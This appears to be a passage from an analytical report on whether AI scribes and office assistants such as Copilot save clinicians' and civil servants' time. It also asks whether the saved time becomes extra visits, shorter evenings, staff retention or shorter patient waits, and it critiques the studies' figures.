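UW Health probably did better than UCLA partly because its clinicians used the scribe more. The scribe wrote 38 percent of all notes during the trial, but that figure includes weeks when clinicians were still waiting for access. Afshar and Baumann put median use at 71 percent, more than twice the rate at UCLA. The trial admitted only clinicians who were willing to use the tool and completed the training, so a hospital that gives every clinician a licence should expect lower use. In a study of several American medical centres, according to TUN's *AI Scribes Ease Doctors’ Paperwork, Modestly Cut EHR Time*,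 only about a third of users used the scribe in at least half of their visits.

Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ambient scribes*, randomised the order in which 160 outpatient clinicians tried two products. One saved 3.2 minutes more note time a day than the other (interval 1.5 to 4.9 minutes). After-hours work in the record barely changed with either. Because every clinician had a scribe, the trial couldn't measure how much time either product saves compared with having none, but it supports the suggestion from the UCLA results that products differ.

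### Stopwatches and logs outside the trials

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) used observers in the consulting room to measure documentation time at Singapore General Hospital. Nine clinicians each held one clinic with an AI scribe that the hospital had built and one without, for a total of 169 consultations. The observers counted all time at the computer as documentation, including time spent waiting for the scribe's draft, correcting it and copying it into the record. With the scribe, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, or 15 percent, though the confidence interval for the reduction ran from 3 seconds to a minute and a half.

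Total time per patient, from preparation to finished note, was 13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians looked at their patients for 77 percent of the visit with the scribe and 70 percent without it. The participants were experienced users who chose which clinics the observers would watch, so any bias probably favours the scribe.

A much larger comparison of whole visits also found no saving. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) covered 11.6 million visits in a Spanish hospital network, 2.3 million of them with a scribe. Visits averaged 15.0 minutes with the scribe and 14.7 without it. However, doctors chose when to use the scribe and may have used it more often for longer consultations.

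*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) followed 100 emergency physicians at Stanford for 13 months. It compared 1,881 encounters in which physicians used DAX, an AI scribe, with 8,463 in which they did not. After adjustment for differences between patients and between physicians, documentation during the shift took 72.6 seconds less per encounter with the scribe, a 28 percent cut for a fairly routine case. The interval around this estimate was narrow, from 63.8 to 81.4 seconds.

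But the physicians decided case by case whether to use the scribe, and they tended to use it for younger and less sick patients. Thirty percent of the scribe encounters took place by video, against 10 percent of the others. To check whether these differences explained the result, Preiksaitis and colleagues looked at tasks that a scribe should not affect, such as entering orders, and found little difference between encounters with and without the scribe.

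That is reassuring, but the UCLA trial gives some reason for doubt. If DAX had saved 28 percent in every UCLA visit where physicians used it, the average over all visits would have been about 9 percent, which is barely consistent with the trial's data. The software may have improved between the two studies, or it may suit emergency notes better. Some of the 73 seconds may also be due to which patients the physicians picked.

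The comparison also matters when doctors already have human scribes. The review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* includes a study by Morey and colleagues in which emergency physicians spent 4.3 minutes in each adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, but only 1.8 minutes with a human one. A hospital that switches to AI scribes can save money while its doctors lose time. According to Afshar and Baumann, UW Health cut the number of clinicians with remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and spent $4.4 million less on the scribes, a saving in wages rather than in doctors' time.

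### Minutes felt and minutes logged

The University of California, San Francisco, offered an AI scribe to all its outpatient physicians. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares how much time 252 adopters thought it saved them with changes in their logged time. Of the adopters, 86.5 percent said the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those who reported a large reduction had not clearly saved more than those who reported a small one or none. A physician whose logged time had not changed had a 31 percent predicted chance of saying the scribe had cut it significantly. For a physician who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, a very large amount, the chance was only 43 percent.

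In the logs, documentation fell from 22.2 minutes per scheduled hour before the scribe to 17.3 after it, a drop of 4.9 minutes. In weeks when physicians used the scribe more, they spent about half a minute less on documentation per scheduled hour for each extra 10 percent of visits in which they used it. They used it in 59 percent of visits on average, which at that rate should have saved about 2.9 minutes. Part of the drop may therefore have had another cause, as it did at UCLA, where the control group also got faster. Most of the saving went to physicians who were already slow at documentation, so a hospital with few licences might give those physicians priority.

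*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that most users of a scribe in another medical group said it saved them hours a week, while the logs showed 13.6 minutes less a day in notes. That daily saving adds up to more than an hour over a five-day week, which is closer to what users reported. However, the log figure covered only the 45 heavier users out of 79, while the survey covered everyone.

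### Office assistants in the British government

The best-known British figure for office work, an average saving of 26 minutes a day, is self-reported. It comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), in which 20,000 government employees had Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, documents and meetings, for three months. Towards the end, 7,115 of them estimated their daily time saving by choosing a range. The analysts averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the highest range as 60 minutes. In a press release, the UK government converted this to nearly two weeks a year per person and called it "a significant productivity boost". The trial had no control group, and the Government Digital Service cautioned that self-reported minutes need careful interpretation.

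The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed Copilot users and 2,535 staff who had no licence for *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Of the users, 63 percent estimated that they saved at least half an hour a day, while the comparison with non-users gave a saving of 19 minutes. The 19-minute figure is hard to interpret. The department calls it a daily average across eight routine tasks, but searching for information alone came out at 26 minutes and writing emails at 25, so it doesn't look like a total for the day. Both groups were still estimating their own time, the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had taken measurements before the trial.

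For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), 300 licence holders returned diaries that listed each task, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts counted the time as a loss if people had thrown the output away or had done the task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on making images into a loss of half an hour. After this adjustment, drafting documents saved the most time, at 1.3 hours.

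The evaluators then watched six people with Copilot and five without it do set tasks, and an analyst who did not know which was which marked the results:

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
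| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) on an email according to the diaries, but 13 seconds when the task was timed. Slides were finished much sooner with Copilot, but they were so inaccurate that somebody would have had to redo them. With eleven participants, none of these results is strong evidence alone, although the gain on summaries is large and came with better accuracy.

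The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. In the department's usage data, licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes. Respondents to the cross-government survey were probably heavier users than average, since 39 percent used Copilot several times a day.

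### Checking the draft

Some of the time a tool saves on writing goes into reading and correcting what it wrote. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care staff saw simulated patients with and without an AI scribe. The scribe cut documentation time by 69 percent, from 36.3 percent of the encounter to 11.2 percent. But staff also had to review and edit the drafts, and the encounters were not significantly shorter overall.

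The corrections are necessary. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported "occasionally" finding clinically significant inaccuracies with both products. Most were omissions or wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. An omission is harder to catch than a wrong word because the physician has to remember what is missing, which is the effort a scribe is supposed to save. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22 percent of diary keepers had noticed Copilot presenting something false as fact, and another 11 percent weren't sure whether they had.

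Nabla saved an average of 23 seconds per note across all visits, or roughly 80 seconds for each visit where physicians used it. A physician who spent another 80 seconds checking each draft would therefore save no time. Better models should leave fewer errors to correct, but someone still has to read each note to find out whether it contains any.

Logs may also miss some of this work. The Stanford log stopped counting after five seconds without activity, so it may have left out time physicians spent reading a long draft without typing or touching the mouse. This would overstate the time the scribe saves. Observers in Singapore, who did count reading time, found a smaller percentage saving than the Stanford logs showed, though the clinics and the software were different too.

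Alcázar-Peral and colleagues used software to compare each draft in the Spanish network with the version the doctor approved, and the two were 87 to 89 percent similar in meaning. That could mean the drafts were good, or that busy doctors approved them with few changes. UW Health had a language model grade nearly 8,000 notes, and their average accuracy score was 4.44 out of 5. But notes with a high average score can still include an occasional dangerous error, so a hospital can't use either figure to decide how long a careful check should take.

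### One scribe, three savings

The Stanford figures show that honest estimates of the time saved can differ widely. A physician who sees 20 patients in an eight-hour shift and uses the scribe at the department's average rate, 18.2 percent of encounters, would use it for three or four patients a shift.

| Measure | Calculation | Saving per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Note time, if the physician used the scribe for every patient | 72.6 seconds × 20 | 24 minutes |
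| Note time, at actual use | 72.6 seconds × 3.64 | 4.4 minutes |
| All time in the record, at actual use | 56.6 seconds × 3.64 | 3.4 minutes |

Preiksaitis and colleagues give the 24 minutes in their summary and state the assumption behind it. The scribe might save that much if physicians used it for every patient and it worked as well for the patients with whom they now avoid it. The 4.4 minutes is closer to what the department gets for its licences. The last row is lower because total time in the record fell by only 56.6 seconds per encounter. Documentation after the shift, for example, rose by 9 seconds.

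Few physicians save close to the average of 3.4 minutes. An earlier analysis of the same department, summarised in the emergency medicine review, found that the top tenth of users accounted for 70 percent of the encounters with a scribe. A few physicians there probably save much more than four minutes a shift, and most save almost nothing.

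## Following the saved time into visits, evenings and output

Saved time raises a clinic's output only if the doctor uses it to see another patient. Spending more time with the same patient may improve care, and finishing work earlier may keep the doctor in the job.

A hospital can trace most of these uses with data it already holds. The appointment system shows extra visits, and the activity log shows earlier finishes in the evening. If doctors spend the saved time on other paperwork, documentation time falls by more than total time in the record. Extra attention to patients is harder to measure, because a 20-minute slot looks the same in the schedule whether or not the doctor was typing. The hospital has to observe consultations or ask patients. Any saved time still unaccounted for is slack or measurement error. The hospital needs all these figures for the same doctors over the same weeks,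 with a comparison group, or it may count the same saved minute towards both an extra visit and an earlier finish.

### Five American medical centres

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren et al., JAMA, 2026) followed 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five American academic medical centres between June 2023 and August 2025. Of these, 1,809 received an AI scribe. The study counts them all as adopters, whether or not they used it, and compares them with colleagues who had no scribe at the time, using difference-in-differences. It reports time in the health record per eight hours of scheduled appointments, roughly a full clinic day.

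Per eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation (95 percent interval 13.7 to 18.3), a cut of 10 percent, and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record overall (9.1 to 17.7), a cut of 3 percent. The 2.6-minute difference may have gone to other work in the record, such as reading old notes or answering patients, but the intervals overlap, so this shift may not have happened. After-hours work fell by 3.1 minutes, which could be chance. Adopters also provided 0.49 more visits a week (0.17 to 0.81), a rise of 1.7 percent.

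"More" here means more than the comparison group's trend would predict. Average weekly visits fell in both groups over the study, by about 1.5 among adopters and 1.8 in the comparison group.

Rotenstein and colleagues estimated revenue by multiplying each clinician's billed office visits at each level by Medicare's 2025 price for that level. Adopters brought in $167 more a month (interval $87 to $248), before subtracting the cost of the scribe. The increase could have come from more visits, higher visit levels or both.

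The after-hours result depends on the analysis. It became a significant fall when the researchers left out either Mass General Brigham or the University of California, Davis, and also when they used an alternative statistical method. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports a clearer result at the Philadelphia-based hospital system, where after-hours work fell by up to 16.6 percent. That figure is the best result, so a hospital should expect a smaller fall on average.

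Some secondary reports present the daily saving as a saving per visit. Yesil Science's *AI scribes are keeping doctors from quitting* (2026), for example, gives 16 minutes "per encounter". That would save a doctor with 20 patients a day more than five hours. But the adopters in the JAMA study had spent only about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours before they got a scribe.

### How much of the saving became visits

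Suppose a clinician has 32 hours of appointments a week and each visit takes 25 minutes. Time spent in the record falls by 13.4 minutes for every eight hours of appointments, or about 54 minutes a week. The extra 0.49 visits a week take about 12 minutes. On these assumptions, less than a quarter of the saved time goes to extra visits.

But the average adopter probably had a much lighter clinic schedule. Adopters saw about 28 patients a week before they got the scribe, which at 25 minutes each fills only 12 hours. Many doctors at academic centres also teach, do research or look after patients on the wards. With 12 scheduled hours, the saving is about 20 minutes a week, and the extra visits take up three fifths of it. The table shows how the time is used under both schedules, in rounded minutes per week.

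| | 32 scheduled hours | 12 scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation time saved | 64 | 24 |
| Time that went to other work in the record | 10 | 4 |
| Total record time saved | 54 | 20 |
| Part of that saving that fell after hours | 12 | 5 |
| Time used by 0.49 extra visits | 12 | 12 |
| Time left for patients, other work or slack | 29 | 3 |

More than half of the 54 minutes has no known use with the full schedule, as sceptics would expect, but clinicians have used nearly all of it with the lighter one. The estimates are too imprecise to establish how much of the time is used, since the interval for extra visits alone runs from 4 to 20 minutes a week. A hospital that wants to know what share of the saved time its own clinicians use should therefore start from their actual scheduled hours.

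Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports a much smaller saving of "approximately two hours per physician annually", or 36 seconds a day over 200 clinic days. The JAMA figure implies about 45 hours over the same 200 days, and about 16 hours even for a doctor with 70 clinic days.

The institute took its figure from a different study, by Tierney and colleagues, of a large health system's first year with scribes. *Beyond human ears* describes what appears to be the same rollout, in which more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million encounters over 14 months. That is only about 25 encounters per physician per month, so the two hours are an average that includes many physicians who rarely used the tool.

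Light use explains only part of the gap. At that rate of use, two hours a year is about 24 seconds per encounter. To save 45 hours a year, a physician would have to use the scribe 34 times every clinic day, which is more patients than most see. The products or the ways of measuring time probably differed as well. Still, because the two-hour figure reflects light use, it is a poor guide to what a regular user would save.

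### A network with larger gains

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, report a much larger increase in work. They studied 1,868 physicians in an academic network of six hospitals that introduced the AI scribe Abridge between May 2024 and November 2025. The network gave physicians access at different times, without telling them the exact date in advance, so the study could compare those who had access with those still waiting. Of the physicians given access, 56 percent produced an AI note within a month, and nearly all did within fourteen months.

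After a physician got access, visits rose by five to six a month, or roughly 1.3 a week, which is more than two and a half times the JAMA estimate. Visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by about three a month. Physicians' output rose by about 35 wRVUs a month, and the increase did not fade over the following year.

The paper's percentages don't match its other numbers. It describes the 35 wRVUs as about 21 percent of an average of 226.8, but 35 is 15 percent of 226.8. A 21 percent increase from that average would be about 48 wRVUs. If the 35 and the 21 percent are both right, the average before access must have been about 167.

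The extra visits also explain too little of the increase. According to the paper, a short, simple visit is worth 1.30 wRVUs and a long, complex one 2.80. Six extra visits, three of them complex, would add about 12 wRVUs. Even on the very generous assumption that all six were complex and three existing visits changed from simple to complex, the gain would be only about 21, leaving about 14 of the 35 unexplained. Some of the rest could come from procedures and hospital care, which also earn physicians wRVUs, but the paper doesn't estimate that work separately.

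The time saved also seems too small to explain the extra visits. Physicians in the sample made an average of 29 AI notes a month. Five or six extra visits of 25 minutes take more than two hours, so each AI note would have to save nearly five minutes to make room for them. The UCLA trial implied a saving of about 80 seconds per visit when physicians used the better of its two scribes. The physicians in the network may have filled gaps in their schedules or worked longer days, but in that case the saved minutes did not make the extra visits possible.

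The increase in visits may still be real. Staggered access is a good way to detect one, and five or six extra visits a month isn't implausible. But a hospital shouldn't budget for the paper's headline gain of 20 percent until somebody has reconciled the figures.

### Why the two estimates differ

At four of the five centres in the JAMA study, clinicians chose whether to have a scribe. Those who chose one were already seeing about two more patients a week than their colleagues and spending 20 minutes longer in the record per eight scheduled hours. The study's method removes constant differences like these, but not the effects of other changes that occur around the time a clinician starts using a scribe. A doctor rebuilding her practice after a long leave may ask for a scribe because she expects more patients, and her visits would have risen anyway. Likewise, a doctor who signs up during an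 unusually bad month of paperwork will probably have a better month next, even without a scribe.

Rotenstein and colleagues looked for such problems. Adopters and non-adopters had followed mostly similar trends before the scribe arrived, and the results barely changed when the comparison group included only clinicians who adopted one later. That makes it less likely that adopters were just a different kind of clinician, but it doesn't explain why each of them signed up when they did.

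Aslim and colleagues avoid much of this problem because physicians did not choose when they got access. But the network's managers decided who went first, and if they began with clinics that were about to expand, the estimate would be too high.

The studies also cover different periods. The JAMA estimates are most reliable for the first five months, whereas Aslim and colleagues followed physicians for a year, as their use of the scribe increased. Experience could explain part of the gap. In the JAMA study, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits added 1.0 visits a week, close to the 1.3 in the network. But 29 AI notes a month is fairly light use, so the network's physicians were not, on average, heavy users by that standard.

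Pay may matter more. Aslim and colleagues note that physicians' contracts typically combine a base salary with a bonus that depends largely on wRVUs, so a physician with such a contract earns more by filling a free half-hour with a patient. None of the five JAMA centres made clinicians book extra patients in return for a scribe, but their doctors may have had similar bonuses, so pay is only a possible explanation.

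In an emergency department, doctors have less control over how many patients arrive. The MGRI blog's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a 2026 study of more than 198,000 emergency encounters at four sites. Documentation took 1.6 minutes less per note with an AI scribe and 3.3 minutes less with a human one, but neither increased physicians' hourly productivity. Human scribes saved twice as much time without raising output, which suggests that a better AI scribe alone would not raise it either.

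### Who decides where the time goes

If saved time turned into visits automatically, the clinicians who saved the most would add the most visits. The JAMA results for separate groups support this only in part:

| Adopters | Minutes less in the record per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits a week (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 25.0 | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | 9.9 | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
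| Women | 19.0 | 0.48 (0.08 to 0.88) |
| Men | 5.9 | 0.51 (0.04 to 0.98) |
| Attending (fully qualified) physicians | 8.2 | 0.24 (−0.09 to 0.57) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 39.3 | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 21.3 | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 9.1 | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.57) |

Only some of the groups that saved more time also added more visits. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and heavy users did, but primary care clinicians saved two and a half times as much time as medical specialists and had no clear increase in visits. Women saved three times as much time as men but added about the same number of visits. Women's after-hours work fell by 6.2 minutes per eight scheduled hours, while men's did not fall, so women seem to have used part of the saved time to finish work earlier.

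Clinics often book appointments weeks ahead in fixed slots, which makes it harder to turn saved time into extra visits. A doctor who saves 13 minutes a day, perhaps a minute at a time, never gets a free 25-minute slot, and she can't carry the minutes over to the next day. A manager would have to add a slot every second day or shorten all of them slightly, then fill the added time with patients. If nobody changes the schedule, the doctor decides how to use the minutes, and if she is on a salary without a volume bonus, she has little reason to ask for more patients.

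A hospital that adds appointment slots takes back some of the free time that made doctors want the scribe, so a business case should not promise both extra revenue and shorter evenings from the same minutes. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants are a partial exception because they saved enough time for some of each. Their after-hours work fell by about 20 minutes per eight scheduled hours while their visits rose. At Jefferson Health, they also got back 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians did, according to Bruce. These clinicians look like a good place to start if a hospital wants more appointments and can't give everyone a scribe.

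Doctors may also give the time to the patient already in the room. At Singapore General Hospital, clinicians looked at their patients more when using the scribe, and visits took about as long as before. Tan and colleagues surveyed 39 patients after consultations with the scribe, and 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, though the patients had no second visit without the scribe to compare. In routine satisfaction surveys at an American medical group, Harvey (2026) found no significant change in patients' ratings of whether the clinician had listened to them. Doctors can probably look at their patients more without patients rating the visit differently.

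Notes can become longer even as they take less time to write. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study with that result, and the emergency physicians' AI notes were longer too. The extra text takes the writer almost no effort because the software produces it, so there is little reason to cut it.

### Saved time in other jobs

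Office workers face a similar choice, often with less close supervision of their time. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026), two economists at the Bank of Korea, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked AI users how the tools had changed the weekly hours they spent on each of their main tasks, and how much they now produced if their output before AI was 100. Workers who had used AI in the previous week reported an average cut of 3.8 percent in working time, although about half had saved roughly no time.

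Workers who saved more time did not report producing more; the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that people used the saved time mainly for leisure on the job, because employers often expect a fixed amount of work and do not raise the target when it takes less time. A clerk who has to process 40 applications a day has no obvious reason to ask for more after finishing early.

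This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Suppose another worker uses AI to write twice as many reports in the same hours. She has turned all her saved time into output, but she might truthfully answer in the survey that she spends no less time on reports, and so look like someone who saved none. Workers like her pull the correlation down even though they do what an optimist would predict. Errors in people's estimates of their own hours and output would also push the correlation towards zero.

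The increase in leisure is also smaller than the conclusion suggests. Among users, leisure's share of time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, while a 3.8 percent time saving could be as much as an hour and a half. Leisure therefore accounts for some of the saved time, and much of the rest may have gone to other tasks or shorter days.

Workers who saved more time reported higher job satisfaction, even after the economists allowed for changes in output. A 10 percent time saving went with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. An employer may therefore have somewhat happier staff even if its output figures show no benefit.

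### Well-being and staff who stay

Happier staff could affect the wider organisation if fewer of them leave or cut their hours. In medicine, this effect may be larger than that of the extra visits, and it doesn't depend on anyone finding a use for the saved minutes. Rebecca Mishuris, the JAMA study's senior author, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the time savings were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" found in earlier studies. In the UCLA trial, too, well-being improved even without a measurable time saving.

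*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) cites an average cost of $800,000 to $1.3 million for each physician who leaves. The extra billing of $167 a month per clinician comes to about $2,000 a year, or $200,000 for a hundred clinicians. If scribes prevented one of those hundred from leaving each year, the hospital would save at least four times as much as it gains from the extra billing.

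Departures could also have a large effect on appointments. If a clinician with 28 visits a week leaves and the post stays empty for six months, the clinic loses about 730 visits, unless colleagues take some of them on. An adopter in the JAMA study added about 25 visits a year, so it would take 29 adopters a year to make up for that vacancy.

Keeping a doctor can benefit a hospital without benefiting the health system. If she would otherwise have moved to a rival across town, her patients could have followed her, so keeping her mostly saves her employer the cost of recruiting. The system gains when a doctor would otherwise have retired early, left medicine or gone part-time. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) cites an estimate that burnout costs the United States $4.6 billion a year through turnover and reduced clinical hours combined. A study that counts only resignations would miss a doctor who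 drops from five days a week to four.

It's uncertain how reliably scribes reduce burnout. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) covered 13 studies of scribes, most of them about Abridge or DAX Copilot. When it pooled the burnout results, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall included no effect. At Harvey's medical group, clinicians spent less time on notes and less time in the record outside working hours, but their burnout symptoms did not change significantly.

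The evidence on staff leaving is weaker still. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cleveland Clinic introduced a scribe to more than 4,000 clinicians in four months. Of the users surveyed, 60 percent agreed that it had made them more likely to remain in practice. Some of the paper's authors work for Ambience, which sells the scribe. More importantly, a doctor who never meant to leave can agree with that statement, so the survey doesn't show that turnover fell. Neither this paper nor the JAMA study counted resignations, yet Yesil Science reported that scribes were already improving retention.

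A hospital system could test whether scribes affect departures and contracted hours by giving access to randomly chosen clinics first and comparing them with clinics still waiting. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would mislead, because doctors who plan to leave soon are unlikely to sign up for training on a new tool, so the volunteers would have lower turnover even if the scribe did nothing. The randomised trial would need a lot of doctors. If 60 out of 1,000 doctors without a scribe left in a year, and 50 out of 1,000 with one, the difference could easily be chance, even though ten fewer departures would be worth at least $8 million.

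## Finding the step that limits the whole process

Patients may wait as long as before even if doctors make good use of all the time they save, because the wait may depend on somebody else. Writing letters or notes faster shortens the wait if the writing took up much of it, or if it frees time for the person patients are waiting to see. A hospital can estimate both before it buys a tool.

### A two-day letter in a 90-day referral

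Suppose Ruth waits 90 days for her cardiology appointment, and the first two days pass before her physician's letter goes out. If a drafting tool removes that delay, she waits 88 days, about 2 percent less.

The general rule is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

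1/((1 − p) + p/s)

For Ruth's letter, p is 2/90, or 0.022. Getting the letter out twice as fast (s = 2) speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.011, which saves her one day. Even if drafting software cut the letter's time to zero, the factor would be only 1.023, and the process would still take 88 days.

The same law can predict a large gain for a different wait, the one between the appointment and a change in Ruth's treatment. Say the cardiologist's reply takes 21 days and the physician acts on it four days later. If a scribe cuts the 21 days to three, Ruth waits seven days for her new treatment instead of 25. Here p is 0.84, s is 7, and the process is 3.6 times as fast. Anyone who claims that a letter tool shortens waiting should therefore say where the wait starts and ends.

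Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another. If two steps overlap, speeding up the shorter one doesn't shorten the whole process. For example, if the insurer takes ten days to authorise Ruth's visit and the clinic triages her letter in the meantime, quicker triage won't bring her appointment forward. The law also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, which is wrong if the tool saves time for the cardiologist.

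### A clinic that is almost full

Cardiologists write notes and letters too. If a scribe saves them enough time for a few more appointments, it adds capacity at the step where patients are queueing, and even a small gain there can have a large effect.

In a simple model of a queue, the mean time a patient spends in the system, from joining the queue to the end of the appointment, is

1/(capacity − arrivals)

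with both measured in patients a week. A clinic that can see 100 patients a week and receives 95 has a mean time of 1/5 of a week, or 1.4 days. If its capacity rises to 102, the mean time falls to 1/7 of a week, or one day. So 2 percent more capacity cuts the time by 29 percent, because the clinic's spare capacity has risen from five patients a week to seven.

A gain of that size is realistic, since Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians with scribes provided 1.7 percent more visits. But the effect depends on how full the clinic is. The same two appointments would cut the time by 4 percent with 50 arrivals a week and by 67 percent with 99.

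If arrivals also rise by two, to 97, spare capacity falls back to five and the gain disappears. This could easily happen, because family doctors may refer patients more readily when the wait is short, and scribes may let those doctors see more patients.

The model assumes that patients arrive at random, that appointment lengths vary at random, and that one doctor sees everybody in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody gives up waiting and that the clinic has run this way long enough for average waits to stabilise. Real waiting lists differ from this. Clinics book fixed slots, so patients arrive more regularly than the model assumes. Specialists see urgent patients first, and some people on the list miss their appointment, recover or pay to go elsewhere.

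Real clinics differ most from this model in their backlogs. The model produces a 90-day wait only if a clinic's capacity exceeds arrivals by less than a tenth of a patient a week, which would be an odd coincidence. A wait that long more often means that referrals exceeded capacity for months or years and the clinic has never caught up.

For a backlog, a simpler calculation works better. If 1,300 people are waiting and the clinic sees 100 a week, a new patient waits 13 weeks, or about 90 days. Suppose 100 new patients also join each week, so the list stays the same length. Two extra appointments a week would shorten the list by 104 people in a year, and the wait would fall to about 82 days. That is still a good result for 2 percent more capacity, but it takes a year. If 103 patients join each week, the list keeps growing even with the extra appointments, only more slowly, so a hospital could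 buy a tool that works and still see its waiting times get worse.

### How to find the constraint

The first job is to map the steps, with the person who does each one. The next is to take the dates of, say, the last hundred referrals from the hospital's records and measure the waits between steps. For Ruth's referral, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Step | Minutes of work | Days until it is done |
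|---|---|---|
| Physician writes and sends the letter | 10 | 2 |
| Coordinator gets the insurer's authorisation | 30 | 10 |
| Specialist triages the letter | 5 | 5 |
| Front desk books the appointment | 10 | 3 |
| Cardiologist sees Ruth | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 85 | 90 |

This referral takes three months but involves less than an hour and a half of work, so the length of a task is a poor guide to how long it delays the patient. Averages can also mislead. If most letters go out the same day but one in ten waits three weeks because somebody is on leave, a drafting tool won't help much, but arranging cover might.

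A step can have a long wait even when it has enough capacity. If the specialist triages letters only on Fridays, a five-minute job can take a week, and triaging a few letters each day would fix the delay at no cost. So the hospital should also look for where work piles up while people at later steps have time to spare. If cardiologists have empty slots because authorisations haven't arrived, the constraint is the insurer, but if authorised patients are waiting for slots, it is the cardiologists.

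The hospital can then test its guess by adding capacity at that step for a few weeks, for example with Saturday clinics or a temporary clerk, and counting how many referrals end in a completed visit. If a temporary typist clears the unsent letters and the cardiologists still see 100 patients a week, letters were not the constraint, and the patients have only moved from one queue to the next. Comparing the results with those of a similar clinic without the extra help makes it easier to separate the effect of the added capacity from seasonal changes in referrals. Once the hospital has relieved one constraint, another step will become the slowest, and the hospital will have to identify it.

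In *Digital morphine*, Segal, Allen and colleagues (2026) argue that the bottleneck in British general practice is the complexity of what GPs have to deal with in 10 to 15 minutes, not typing speed. Outside the consultation, they point to the pile of hospital letters, repeat prescriptions and test results, and they expect AI that processes this pile to free far more capacity than scribes do. That is plausible, but theirs is an opinion article and doesn't time the steps. Their claim that scribes do not increase the number of patients seen is also too strong, because Rotenstein and colleagues found a small increase.

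### Referral letters in England and on the Gold Coast

Cresswell and colleagues are among the few researchers to have followed an AI scribe on both sides of a referral, in general practices and in hospital clinics. They interviewed 45 people, including managers and suppliers, and watched consultations for 16 hours. Overall, respondents reported no material time savings from the version built into the health record. The researchers had hoped to estimate how long key tasks took before and after the scribe arrived, but participants could not give reliable figures. The researchers did not measure waiting times or the number of patients seen, and they did the follow-up interviews only a few weeks after the scribe arrived, so the study can't rule out a later effect.

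A letter drafter might do little where writing letters is already quick. Before the pilot, an observer at one large general practice noted that writing notes and dictating letters took minimal time. According to a supplier, the pilot also created a new bottleneck, because clinicians kept wanting to adjust the software's instructions for what to put in a letter and each change had to wait for the hospital organisation's approval.

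The public health service on Australia's Gold Coast ran and evaluated a 16-week trial of an AI scribe in outpatient clinics. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 clinicians used the scribe in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 84 percent said it had improved their efficiency. The trial measured the quality of notes, how much clinicians edited them, and what staff and patients thought, but not waiting times, throughput or cost.

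The trial would have been a poor test of waiting times anyway, because the median clinician used the scribe only twice a week. Even if it had saved five minutes each time, that would have been ten minutes a week. Use also varied by specialty. Over the whole trial, the ten orthopaedic clinicians averaged seven consultations each with the scribe, while the 17 in paediatrics averaged 132. In orthopaedics, junior doctors usually wrote the notes and preferred them short, so a scribe could save little time.

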